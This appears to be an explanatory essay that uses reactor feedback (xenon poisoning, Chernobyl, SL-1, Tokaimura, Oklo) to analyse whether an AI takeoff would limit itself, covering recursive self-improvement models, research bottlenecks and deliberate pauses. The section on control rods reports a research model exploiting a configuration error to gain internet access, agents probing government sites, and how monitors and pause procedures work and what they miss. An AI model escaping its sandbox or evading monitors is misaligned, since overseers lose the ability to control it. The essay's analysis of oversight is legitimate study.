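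The next most important poison, samarium-149, settles at the same concentration whatever the power. It is stable, so only neutron capture removes it, and a higher flux speeds up its production and removal by the same factor. Samarium therefore lowers reactivity but does not help stabilise the power. An IAEA training page puts the reactivity loss at no more than 1,000 pcm.

Fuel burnup, the consumption of the uranium, depends on the total energy released and takes months or years to matter. Designers load more fuel than the reactor needs at first and offset the excess with control rods or with burnable poisons, such as boron, which lose their effect as they absorb neutrons.

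### The B Reactor at Hanford

Xenon surprised the builders of the first large reactor. DuPont built the B Reactor at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium for the Manhattan Project. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *B Reactor*, it was designed to run at 250 MW. That was more than a million times the power Chicago Pile-1 had reached. The earlier pile's neutron flux had been so low that there was too little xenon to notice.

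B Reactor started up on 26 September 1944 and shut down on its own the next day. "The reactor went dead, just plain dead!" the physicist Leona Woods Marshall recalled in the Los Alamos Daily Post's *How B Reactor Worked And Its Mysterious Failure*. It started up again some hours later.

The reactor's recovery suggested that whatever had stopped it was decaying. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Control Room*, DuPont's Crawford Greenewalt remembers plotting the data, getting a straight line and concluding that he was looking at radioactive decay. (Exponential decay gives a straight line on semi-log paper, not on the log-log paper he remembers using.) The physicist John Wheeler, who had warned that fission products might poison the reaction, proposed that iodine was decaying into a xenon isotope that strongly absorbs neutrons. Enrico Fermi then calculated that xenon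 was the cause and that additional reactivity would overcome it.

DuPont already had the means to add it, because its engineer George Graves had insisted on room for more than the 1,500 fuel tubes that Fermi reportedly thought sufficient. The pile had 2,004. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the bomb programme, some scientists had complained that DuPont was being too cautious. The operators loaded the additional tubes, and the reactor discharged its first irradiated uranium on Christmas Day.

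Xenon could stop the reactor completely until the operators loaded a third more tubes with fuel. The extra fuel raised the available reactivity above the most that xenon could take away, so xenon no longer limited the reactor's power, even though none of it had been removed.

### A brake that acts hours late

Xenon also responds in the wrong direction at first. When power rises, the larger neutron flux destroys xenon faster, while iodine already in the fuel keeps producing it at the old rate. The xenon level therefore falls, which pushes power up further. According to the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Physics and Reactor Theory*, it reaches a minimum after about four to six hours and takes 40 to 50 hours to settle at its new, higher level. After a cut in power, the sequence reverses, and xenon rises just when operators may want reactivity to restore power.

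The effect is largest after a complete shutdown, because the iodine keeps decaying into xenon but no neutrons remain to destroy it. For a reactor that had been running at a flux of 5 × 10¹³, the two equations give a xenon peak about nine hours after shutdown, at 2.6 times the running level. At three times that flux, the peak comes after ten or eleven hours and is about six times the running level. The limit of 3,000 pcm holds only at a steady power, because it depends on neutrons destroying the xenon. The stock of iodine grows in proportion to power, with no such limit.

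Operators may therefore be unable to restart a reactor until the xenon has decayed. *Effects of 135Xe* estimates that overriding the peak in a CANDU would take more than 10,000 pcm of reactivity. Operators can withdraw the adjuster rods to offset the xenon, but this adds only about 1,500 pcm, enough for roughly the first 30 minutes after the shutdown. After that, they have to wait until 35 to 40 hours after the shutdown. Because the rods move slowly, the staff have only about 20 minutes to decide whether to restart, according to *CANDU Fundamentals* (2004). It recommends procedures that forbid attempts to "beat the poison out", because the deadline would tempt staff to take short cuts in checking what had gone wrong.

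In a large core, the delay can also make power swing from one region to another. If a control rod moves and the left side becomes slightly more powerful than the right, xenon on the left burns away faster, so power there rises further while xenon accumulates on the right. The left side also produces more iodine. Hours later, this iodine has decayed into xenon, and power falls on the left and rises on the right. The Department of Energy gives a period of about 15 hours for this oscillation and warns that local power can change by a factor of three or more with little change in the total.

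A strong negative temperature coefficient damps these swings because the side with more power heats up and immediately loses reactivity. When the power is steady, xenon helps a little because it is most concentrated where the flux is highest. In a CANDU, it lowers the power of the hottest fuel bundle by about 5%.

### Chernobyl and the void coefficient

At Chernobyl, xenon contributed to the accident because of how the operators tried to compensate for it. The plant's RBMK reactors used graphite as the moderator and water only as the coolant, so steam could raise the reactivity. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by the IAEA's nuclear safety advisory group, reports a calculated reactivity change for each additional 1% of steam of −13 pcm with fresh fuel and +20 to +25 pcm with the partly used fuel of normal operation. Losing all the water from a core with partly used fuel would have added four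 or five dollars of reactivity.

The design documents described the void coefficient as negative. This mistake was not obvious in normal operation, because other feedbacks outweighed the effect of steam and a rise in power still reduced reactivity overall. But the void coefficient became more positive as the operators withdrew control rods.

On 25 April 1986 the operators began reducing the power of Unit 4 for a test. They wanted to find out whether a turbine, as it ran down, could keep the coolant pumps going after a loss of electricity. The plant tracked its reserve of control as an operating reactivity margin, the reactivity that the inserted rods were holding back, counted in standard rods. The minimum was 15. The IAEA report includes these values:

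| Time | State of the reactor | Margin, in rods |
|---|---|---|
| 25 April, 01:06 | Power reduction begins | 31 |
| 07:10 | About half power | 13.2 |
| 15:20 | About half power | 16.8 |
| 23:10 | Reduction resumes | 26 |
| 26 April, 01:22:30 | 200 MW, just before the test | 8 |

The margin's fall and recovery on 25 April look like the normal xenon curve after a cut to half power. The electricity grid controller in Kiev had asked the plant to postpone the test, and by the time the operators resumed, most of the margin had returned. At 00:28, while they were switching between automatic control systems, the power dropped from about 500 MW to 30 MW or less. With so few neutrons to destroy it, the xenon built up, and the operators withdrew rods to compensate, which reduced the margin again. They got the power back to 200 MW and decided to go ahead, though the test plan called for 700 MW.

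The operators probably didn't know the margin. The computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes per calculation, and engineers at another plant worked out the final figure of eight rods only after the accident. The operators also didn't know why the margin mattered so much. They thought of it as a reserve for keeping the power evenly distributed, but with so few rods in the core, the effect of steam outweighed the negative feedbacks, so a rise in power increased reactivity.

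The test began at 01:23:04. Four of the eight pumps slowed down, which increased the steam in the core, and 36 seconds later an operator pressed the emergency button. This probably made things worse, because a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod. As a fully withdrawn rod moved down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and added reactivity there. Xenon in the middle of the core had left the top and bottom running almost as separate reactors, so power could surge in the bottom alone. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, but alarms for a rapid rise in power came three seconds after the button was pressed, and a signal of a ruptured fuel channel came after nine.

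The advisory group thought that the rods had probably been decisive, but that nobody could say for certain what started the surge. Staff at another RBMK plant, Ignalina, had discovered the fault in the rods in 1983, but the designers had not corrected it. *Reactivity calculations of the Chernobyl accident* finds that xenon had no influence during the surge itself, which was over far too quickly.

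### SL-1: a surge that ended itself

SL-1, a small military reactor in Idaho, had negative feedback because water was its moderator, so steam reduced the reactivity. On the night of 3 January 1961, three men were reassembling the control-rod drives on the shut-down reactor when the central rod came out of the core. According to the Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor*, investigators spent nearly two years reconstructing the accident and found that only someone lifting the rod by hand fitted the evidence.

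The man lifting the rod had little room for error. According to figures in Atomic Insights' *What Caused the SL-1 Accident*, an article on a nuclear engineer's blog, the reactor became prompt critical with the rod about 50 centimetres out, only about 10 centimetres past the point where it first became critical. The core was also more reactive than planned because its strips of burnable poison had deteriorated and lost some of their boron.

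Another Atomic Insights article, *Accident Consequences*, puts the peak at nearly 20,000 MW, more than 6,000 times the rated power and close to the upper estimate for the burst that destroyed BORAX-I. The pulse lasted about four milliseconds before steam and the destruction of the fuel ended it, without any action by the crew or a safety system. But the heat had turned the water around the fuel to steam so suddenly that the steam drove the water above it against the top of the vessel. Plugs, fuel fragments and other metal flew out, and the explosion killed all three men.

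### Tokaimura: twenty hours at low power

The accident at Tokaimura in Japan released its energy much more slowly. On 30 September 1999, workers at a nuclear fuel plant put about 16 kilograms of enriched uranium, dissolved in acid, into a tank with a limit of 2.4 kilograms. According to the French atomic energy commission, CEA, the jacket of cooling water around the tank reflected escaping neutrons back into the solution, which raised k above 1.

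Nuclear Engineering International's *Taking toll at Tokai Mura* reports that neutron detectors two kilometres from the 1999 Tokaimura criticality accident recorded a large spike, then slightly elevated readings for 17½ hours. There was no explosion. Heat and gas bubbles made the solution less reactive, but the reactivity returned whenever the solution cooled or the bubbles escaped. The World Nuclear Association's *Tokaimura Criticality Accident 1999* describes the reaction as stopping and restarting, while the detector readings suggest it continued at a fairly steady low level.

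Either way, the power was low. Japan's Science and Technology Agency estimated the total at 2.5 × 10¹⁸ fissions, nearly half of them in an early phase, according to the WISE Uranium Project, a site that documents the nuclear fuel industry. This would have used up about a milligram of uranium-235 and released about 80 MJ, as much as the BORAX-I experimenters had expected from their final burst. After the early phase, the power averaged around 600 watts over most of 20 hours, less than many hair dryers use.

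A research reactor can run safely at 600 watts because it has shielding, but the tank had none. Three workers received severe radiation doses, and two died. The reaction also exposed people living nearby, according to Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, and it showed no sign of ending. The cooling water helped sustain it by reflecting neutrons and carrying away heat. Early the next morning, plant staff went in and stopped the reaction by draining the cooling jacket, then added boron to keep it from restarting.

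### The natural reactors at Oklo

The longest record of self-limiting chain reactions comes from natural reactors in what is now Gabon. Two billion years ago, natural uranium contained about 3.7% uranium-235, compared with 0.7% today, which made it roughly as reactive as the fuel in modern power plants. Groundwater seeped into rich uranium deposits and served as the moderator. *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) reports that 16 natural reactors, at Oklo and two neighbouring sites, were active over a few hundred thousand years.

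*Record of Cycling Operation of the Natural Nuclear Reactor* (Meshik, Hohenberg and Pravdivtseva, 2004) reports that the reactors operated for 150,000 years. In that time they consumed more than five tonnes of uranium-235, at an average power of only about 100 kilowatts. Meshik and colleagues concluded that at least one reactor ran in cycles, on for half an hour and off for at least two and a half hours. Heat turned the water that served as moderator to steam, which stopped the chain reaction until the rock cooled and the water returned.

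Xenon provides the evidence for this timing, a use separate from its role in slowing reactors. Several stable isotopes of xenon form at the end of decay chains that take from about a minute to many hours. A mineral next to the uranium could trap xenon only when the mineral was cool, so the isotopes that formed soonest after fission mostly escaped. The mixture in the mineral therefore depends on how long each pulse lasted and how long the cooling took.

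Meshik and colleagues varied these two times to match three measured isotope ratios, but no combination matched all three. One combination matched two ratios, and it matched the third only if 37% of the long-lived iodine-129 had since leaked out of the mineral. That is plausible because iodine dissolves easily, but fitting two adjustable times to two ratios leaves no data to test the model. The chemist Paul Kuroda's earlier estimate of a 2.5-hour cooling period, based on other samples, gives the model some support. However, according to *Oklo reactors and implications for nuclear science* (2014), he assumed that the reactor was on for much longer than it was off.

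The reactors may also have run steadily. *Natural Nuclear Reactor Oklo and Variation of Fundamental Constants Part 1* calculates that under the high pressure deep underground, the water would have become less dense as it warmed, and the core would have settled at 725 ± 55 K. It also allows for pulses if the water boiled away. Another proposal is that the reaction crept through the ore, in Meshik and colleagues' words, "like a flame over a wet log", as neutron-absorbing impurities burned up at one edge of the active zone and the uranium ran down at the other.

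In the explanations that rely on water, the natural reactors limited themselves without a designer because the ore could sustain a chain reaction only when wet, and the reaction drove the water out. The 16 known cases may be a favourable sample, though, because a deposit that blew itself apart would have scattered much of the evidence. Steam was probably the main brake at Oklo, as it was at SL-1, but the Oklo reactors started more gently. Groundwater seeping into rock adds reactivity slowly enough for the heat to keep pace, whereas a man lifting a control rod can add several dollars of reactivity in a fraction of a second.

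## What would count as power, heat and poison in an AI takeoff

A reactor can model an AI takeoff only if its main quantities have counterparts in AI research. In the table, power stands for the rate of AI progress. This is the closest match because both are rates.

| In a reactor | In AI research | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Rate of progress | Many forecasts concern capability, which is a level |
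| Energy released so far | Capability gained so far | Energy leaves the core, but capability stays and speeds up later research |
| Multiplication factor, k | Further progress that each gain causes on the next trip round the loop | Nobody has measured it directly |
| Generation time | Time from an AI system to its improved successor | Some loops take seconds and others decades |
| Outside neutron source | Human research | People also steer the loop and check its results |
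| Heat | Crowding, as experiments wait for chips and results wait for review | AI may find ways to relieve it |
| Cooling | More chips, faster review | AI progress can help pay for it |
| Poison | Flaws that come to light late | They have no fixed half-life |
| Fuel burnup | Easy ideas already used up | A new approach can supply more |
| Control rods | Deliberate pauses | No single operator controls every laboratory |

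*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) comes closest to defining the multiplication factor. Its "recursive reproduction number" divides the boost that a small gain in AI's research ability gives to later research by how much harder the same gain makes further progress. The boost includes only what survives testing, training and deployment. The effect of a small improvement grows from one development cycle to the next when the ratio is above 1 and fades when it is below 1.

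A ratio below 1 still allows a lot of progress. Burtsev's baseline scenario has no feedback from AI to research. It reaches broadly competent AI after 24 years, a figure he took from expert surveys, and superintelligence after 96. Adding weak feedback, with the ratio always below 1, brings these dates forward to 21 and 74 years. In a third scenario the ratio rises a little above 1 and drops back well before the first threshold, yet the dates move to 13 and 25 years. The rising difficulty of research ends the amplification there without taking back any capability. (Burtsev chose the inputs to illustrate the mechanism, and doesn't offer the dates as forecasts.)

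Ideas also spread differently from neutrons. A neutron can split only one nucleus, and it is lost if it escapes the core. A better training method can serve every later model, and if it leaks to a rival, both companies have it. In another of Burtsev's scenarios, three laboratories each have a ratio below 1, but they exchange so much that the group's ratio is above 1. Similarly, two lumps of uranium that are each too small to sustain a reaction can sustain one when placed side by side. So the core may correspond to the whole industry, and a brake on one company may do little to limit the industry.

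The analogy should distinguish heat from burnup. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of self-improving AI, lists diminishing returns, computing bottlenecks and rising validation costs as possible limits on long-term growth. Bottlenecks in computing and validation resemble heat because they ease if research slows down or someone adds capacity. Diminishing returns depend on how much researchers have already discovered, and pausing research doesn't make the remaining ideas easier to find. They are therefore more like burnup, or like the heat in a reactor pulse, which has no time to escape.

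Poison is the loosest match. Xenon-135 is a by-product of fission that slows the reaction hours later and then decays. A flaw in training code could behave a little like this if it weakened later models until somebody found it. There is a small example of such a delay in mathematics. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its models on 6 October 2026 and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error.

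### Levelling off in rate or in capability

A power plant running at constant power is in a steady state, but it keeps releasing energy. If power stands for the rate of AI progress, a plateau means that progress continues at a steady pace, which could be very fast. Toby Ord gives an example in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stayed at ten, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate. A plateau means that progress has stopped only if power stands for capability.

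Ord separates three kinds of limit. A ceiling on capability turns the curve into a flat line, a cap on the amount gained each year turns it into a sloping straight line, and a cap on the percentage growth rate turns it into an exponential. Suppose that capability stands at 100 on some scale, and compare a ceiling of 200, a cap of 100 points a year and a cap of 100% a year:

| After | Ceiling on capability | Cap on yearly gain | Cap on growth rate |
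|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 3 years | 200 | 400 | 800 |
| 5 years | 200 | 600 | 3,200 |
| 10 years | 200 | 1,100 | 102,400 |

People could reasonably describe all three as a takeoff that limited itself, and after one year they look the same.

The limits could also take effect one after another. Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely, since training and experiments can only be shortened so far. If each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage, this minimum caps the growth rate. Progress would first speed up as AI took over the research, then continue as a much faster exponential, and flatten only when capability approached a ceiling. The reactor's steady power corresponds to the exponential phase, when capability is climbing fastest.

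Whether a curve has levelled off also depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, each 400-point lead multiplies the odds of winning by ten. A program that gains 100 points a year is improving at a constant rate in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow by 78% a year. A system whose test score rises from 99% to 99.9% seems to have levelled off, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes.

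### Four questions for a brake

The reactors described so far suggest four questions to ask of anything that might slow a takeoff:

- Does it oppose growth?
- Is it strong enough for the excess?
- Does it act faster than the growth it has to check?
- Does it saturate, or can someone remove it?

Growth can also have effects that speed it up. At Chernobyl, steam added reactivity, and the amount depended on how many control rods were in the core. Better AI systems earn money that buys chips, so the supply of computing power may rise with capability. An effect can also change direction as growth continues. More AI agents might speed up a project that has plenty of unclaimed work, then slow it down once they spend most of their time waiting for one another.

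To judge a brake's strength, we can divide the excess by the brake, just as we divided added reactivity by the temperature coefficient to get the rise in temperature. Suppose that each round of progress causes 1.2 times as much progress in the next, and that every doubling of software quality lowers this factor by 0.02. After ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, the factor is back at 1 and progress is at its fastest. A reactor pulse releases about as much energy after its peak as before it, and progress would similarly fade out only after about twenty doublings, a millionfold gain. If each doubling lowered the factor by 0.1 instead, the takeoff would also end, but progress would peak after two doublings and stop after about four, at about sixteen times the starting level. These figures leave out whatever human researchers would add.

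Speed matters because growth continues until the brake acts. Say that capability grows exponentially, and that some brake would hold it at a certain level if it acted at once. If the brake acts late, capability has by then passed that level by a factor of

e^(growth rate × lag)

This is the same as doubling once for every doubling time that fits into the lag:

| Capability doubles every | Lag of 1 month | Lag of 3 months | Lag of 12 months |
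|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 3 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 1 month | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

A three-month delay hardly matters at the slowest of these rates, but at the fastest it lets capability overshoot by a factor of eight. The formula assumes a constant growth rate, so the true overshoot is larger if progress is still accelerating. Late feedback can bring a reactor's power back down, but an overshoot in AI capability may be permanent because people would still know how to build the models.

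A delay in the loop itself has the opposite effect. Ord showed that it keeps growth from becoming infinite at a finite date, though growth can still be extremely fast. In the equations that Li and colleagues use, once growth is well under way, the logarithm of capability increases by a factor of r, the returns to research, over each delay. With a three-month delay and their illustrative r of 1.39, a tenfold gain would become about 24-fold after three months and nearly 5,000-fold after a year.

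Burtsev finds that however much research goes on at once, the effect of an improvement can grow no faster than the natural logarithm of his ratio, divided by the delay. For a ratio of 1.5 and a half-year delay, that means doubling about every ten months. Whether a brake is fast enough therefore depends on how long it takes compared with the loop's doubling time. A delay of hours, like xenon's, would be far too slow for a reactor pulse but practically instantaneous for AI research.

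A brake that works at first can later fail. Xenon poisoning has a maximum at steady power, and the operators at Hanford overcame it by loading more fuel. Similarly, a brake that comes from limited chips works only while the number of chips stays fixed. A brake therefore has to be strong enough to offset both the initial excess and any excess that people and AI systems could add later.

### Objections to the comparison

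Reactors limit themselves because engineers design them to. US law requires this. Criterion 11 of *10 CFR 50 App A*, the federal regulations on reactor design, requires that a reactor's prompt inherent feedback tend to counter a rapid rise in reactivity while it is producing power. Criterion 12, reproduced in an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on reactor safety, requires designers either to rule out dangerous power oscillations or to be able to detect and suppress them. Applicants for a construction permit must set out their main design criteria in advance, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*. Engineers can then measure the feedback in small steps, as they did at EBR-II. Working power plants are the ones that got through these requirements and tests, so their good behaviour is poor evidence about a chain reaction that nobody designed.

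AI research has no equivalent of Criterion 11. Burtsev acknowledges that no direct measurements determine the strength of the feedback in his model or how quickly research gets harder. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, accepts that it is hard to make safety arguments for AI as rigorous as those for nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings "emergent complexity". The same problem would make it hard to use tests on weaker systems to certify that AI progress has a natural brake. BORAX-I was a much simpler system, but its designers, extrapolating from milder tests, still did more damage to the reactor than they intended.

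The natural reactors at Oklo partly answer this objection, since they limited themselves without a designer. They show that a brake can exist by accident, but they give no reason to expect one in AI research, let alone one of the right strength. Showing that an accidental brake passes the four questions requires evidence about that brake, since the safety record of power plants doesn't apply to it.

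A deeper difference is that AI research can work on its own bottlenecks, whereas neutrons cannot change how readily uranium-238 captures them. AI systems that run short of chips can look for experiments that need fewer, and those held up by review can build better tools for checking. In Burtsev's model, a new architecture or training method can move the frontier outwards, which makes research easier again and immediately raises the ratio. A takeoff could then level off and restart several times.

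This objection has only partial answers. Removing a bottleneck is itself a research problem, and it may also get harder with each success. Human researchers have always worked on their bottlenecks, so estimates of how fast ideas get harder to find already include some of this effort. Ingenuity can reduce some bottlenecks only slowly, such as the years it takes to build a chip factory. These points don't rule out AI systems removing bottlenecks faster than people have. The reactor comparison doesn't help here, because nothing in a reactor core looks for ways around the feedback.

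Some critics object that a nuclear pile has two variables, while the simplest models of AI self-improvement have one. In a pile, the fissile material sets the multiplication factor, and the number of neutrons can grow explosively. Adding neutrons doesn't make a subcritical pile critical. In the simplest models of self-improvement, intelligence both grows and determines how fast it grows. These critics consider fire a better comparison, because it produces the heat that keeps it going.

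The objection works against Chicago Pile-1, where k stayed practically fixed during a run. It is weaker against a power reactor, whose output heats the fuel and so changes k. In Burtsev's model of AI, a small gain in capability corresponds to the pile's neutrons, and the ratio between feedback and research difficulty corresponds to its fuel. More money, researchers or computing power can speed up research without moving that ratio across 1, much as extra neutrons don't change k. In practice the speed of research and the ratio are less separate, since Burtsev adds that more computing power can also strengthen the feedback or shorten the cycle.

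Burtsev's model weakens one popular reading of the pile analogy, described by Grace, in which adding intelligence does little until it reaches some critical level and sets off a chain reaction. In the model, the threshold depends on how the whole research process is arranged, including how efficiently people test and adopt what AI produces, so it need not lie at any particular level of intelligence. A laboratory could cross it without noticing, because progress would at first look like ordinary acceleration.

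### Control rods and deliberate pauses

All the brakes described so far are inherent, meaning growth itself produces them. Reactors also have controls, which US federal regulations define as mechanisms "the manipulation of which directly affects the reactivity or power level". An emergency shutdown system counts as a control even when it is automatic, because it depends on instruments to detect trouble and machinery to respond. US rules require such a system in addition to inherent feedback. The EBR-II tests were remarkable because they relied on inherent feedback, without engineers moving the control rods.

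AI companies have begun to build something like control rods. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). Monitors had caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

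OpenAI can now stop its models quickly. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself goes down, much as control rods in many reactors drop into the core when their magnets lose power. Reaching a decision can take longer. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), under procedures that OpenAI announced in August, monitoring tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm before they must pause the run. Even an hour's delay would be short compared with the pace of a takeoff, since capability that doubled every month would grow by only about 0.1% in that time.

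These stops are fast and, within one company, as strong as anyone could want, but they aren't feedback in the reactor's sense, because growth doesn't trigger them. A security failure set off the September pause. The monitors would have reason to act if a weak model escaped its sandbox, but not if a model improved rapidly while staying inside. The response also doesn't get stronger as progress speeds up. Someone decides when to stop and when to restart, and a pause by itself doesn't change the multiplication factor. An eleven-day pause in training delays a takeoff by at most about eleven days, unless the company uses the time to change how it does research.

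If stronger models caused more incidents, and every incident led to a pause, growth would slow itself in a rough way. But that would depend on people and their rivals continuing to pause. When OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. In September the heads of both companies were calling for a slowdown, Condon reports, while President Donald Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

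A rule that tied the stop to capability would be closer to feedback. Ord mentions speed limits on the monthly increase in capability and compulsory pauses at set levels. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an article on ai-today.org, describes a similar, later proposal from OpenAI. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each new threshold before going further, and one measure of progress would be how well a model predicts text. Growth in capability would then trigger the stop, as rising power triggers a reactor's automatic shutdown. The rule would still need someone to take the measurements and every leading laboratory to comply, and the proposal doesn't yet specify the exact threshold or what a company would have to do to pass.

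## The case for an early stall and the case for a late plateau

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that an AI takeoff would eventually slow down by itself, even if nobody stopped it. They disagree about how far it would go first. Some expect AI to make research a few times faster and then meet obstacles that more intelligence can't remove. Others think those obstacles will take hold only after AI systems have far surpassed the people who built them, so the eventual plateau would offer little reassurance.

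### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves published the article "The Singularity Isn't Near", a reply to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted that superhuman AI would transform the world by 2045. According to the outline in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers. Developers could get that software by understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought none of these was likely by 2045, because of what they called the complexity brake.

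The complexity brake is the idea that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge and complicated theory they need for the next step. The main example was the brain. The economist Arnold Kling suggests in *The Complexity Brake* that the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that Newton had made a hopelessly complex world simpler. The brake resembles fuel burnup in a reactor.

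Later events have weakened the part about brains. Developers trained large neural networks on data without waiting for neuroscience, and the resulting systems now do much of the work of AI research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI wrote over 80% of the approved code at Anthropic by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025.

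The general claim has held up better. Chan and colleagues accept that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed far more research labour to keep progressing at the same rate. But the complexity brake is not quantified. AI Impacts points out that we can't work out whether progress will reach a particular point by a particular date just from knowing that it is slow and has a long way to go.

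### The slowest tasks set the pace

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet made a broader argument against an intelligence explosion. He argued that a mind is only one part of a larger system that includes its body, its surroundings and the culture it learns from. If one part improves, the others limit the gain, so he concluded that self-improving systems tend not to explode. He also thought that intelligence is always specialised. That was easier to believe in 2017, when the best-known AI systems each did one job, such as playing Go. Google now uses AI, to varying degrees, in almost all its coding, technical design and search for research ideas, according to Chan and colleagues. But Chollet's argument about bottlenecks doesn't depend on whether AI is specialised.

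The economist Benjamin Jones makes the argument more precise in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He divides research into tasks, some for people and some for machines, and asks how much faster research would go if the machines became vastly better at theirs. In his main example, the pace of research is the harmonic mean of the output on each task, an average dominated by the smallest values. If two tasks each have an output of 1, raising one to a million only raises the harmonic mean from 1 to just under 2.

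Suppose that machine tasks take up a third of the budget, roughly the share of US research spending that doesn't go on labour. In this model, they also account for a third of what holds the research back. If machines became infinitely good at their tasks, that third would vanish and research would go 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory could also move the money it had spent on machines to the human tasks, which would increase their output by another factor of 1.5. Research would then go 2.25 times as fast, which is the most that smarter machines could achieve.

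To go beyond that, AI has to take over tasks that people do now. Jones's formula gives these limits for infinitely capable machines:

| Share of human tasks that AI takes over | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| None | 2.25 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 50% | 9 |
| 90% | 225 |
| 99% | 22,500 |

The rate of progress levels off here, but capability would keep rising, at most 2.25 or 9 times as fast as before. Jones adds that the gain would shrink over time in fields where ideas get harder to find.

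His best evidence for strong bottlenecks comes from his own field, economics. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression, a standard statistical calculation, would take him a lifetime by hand but takes his computer a minute. Economists have had that advantage for decades, yet their understanding of the economy has improved far more slowly than their computing speed, because most of their work wasn't this kind of calculation.

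Chan and colleagues report that AI was doing 1% of Anthropic's research and development work by itself in March 2026, with people supervising only in broad terms, and 26% by August. If 26% were the share in Jones's table, AI could make research at most about four times as fast. The two measures probably don't match closely, and AI companies may divide their budgets very differently from the average US laboratory. But the rise from 1% took only five months, and the limits in the table increase very steeply towards the bottom.

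So the same model can support either forecast. Once AI does all the tasks, the model sets no limit. Jones expects modest gains in drug development and particle physics, which need many experiments, but thinks superintelligence could multiply progress enormously in fields where nearly all the work is thinking, such as pure mathematics or software design.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who study the economics of AI progress, doubt that AI research can advance on ideas alone, as pure mathematics can. It also needs experiments, and experiments need chips. A million automated researchers sharing a fixed number of chips would think of far more experiments than they could run.

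Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) puts more weight on what happens outside the laboratory. It compares AI to electricity, which took decades to change the economy because factories had to reorganise around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people and institutions to adopt AI about as gradually. Chan and colleagues concede that even superhuman AI would have to wait for physical experiments, supply chains and regulators. But slow adoption by hospitals or factories wouldn't by itself slow a takeoff within an AI company, where the developers are also the first users.

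### Limits that come too late

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky's main theoretical work on the subject, examines returns on cognitive investment, meaning how much more a mind can put into its next improvement after it has put effort into improving its own thinking. Yudkowsky defended his view of these returns in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. By then he preferred the term "capability gain", with self-improvement as only one of its causes. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, had just surpassed all human knowledge of the game in three days without redesigning itself.

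Yudkowsky accepts that physics limits any mind, but he calls inferring safety from those limits the "bounded, therefore harmless" fallacy. A supernova's heat is finite, but a fireproof suit still wouldn't protect anyone from it. He also thinks that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them. For example, a lack of wheat didn't stop the world economy from growing in 1200.

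The economic example is weaker evidence about a takeoff than it seems, because the world economy had a growing population and, more recently, a growing number of researchers. It shows that people can get around bottlenecks while they keep adding inputs, but a self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue without any outside increase in inputs.

Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution is more relevant. A large brain needs a lot of energy, so natural selection should increase its size only until the benefit of a little more brain no longer exceeds the burden of feeding it. Over the last few million years, our ancestors' brains kept growing. Yudkowsky concludes that additional brain was becoming more valuable, presumably because the brain's "software" was improving too. This would be a case of rising returns to intelligence, though a better diet could also have allowed brains to grow by making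 them easier to feed. The evidence also concerns survival and reproduction, and returns in AI research could behave differently.

Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster and who have computers but can't do new experiments in physics or biology. Allowing for bottlenecks, he guesses that AI progress might go 50 times as fast, whereas Jones's formula, with the same assumptions as in the table, gives a factor of about eight. Even at the lower figure, the researchers would make about eight years of progress in one year, which would be a large change and hardly a stall.

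Yudkowsky blames much of the slowness of modern science on how badly people work together. Garry Kasparov won a single game of chess against thousands of people who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. Human speech is slow, and Yudkowsky doesn't expect a unified AI to have the same difficulty. But an automated laboratory might consist of many separate agents, and if they had trouble combining their work, their research could be slowed too.

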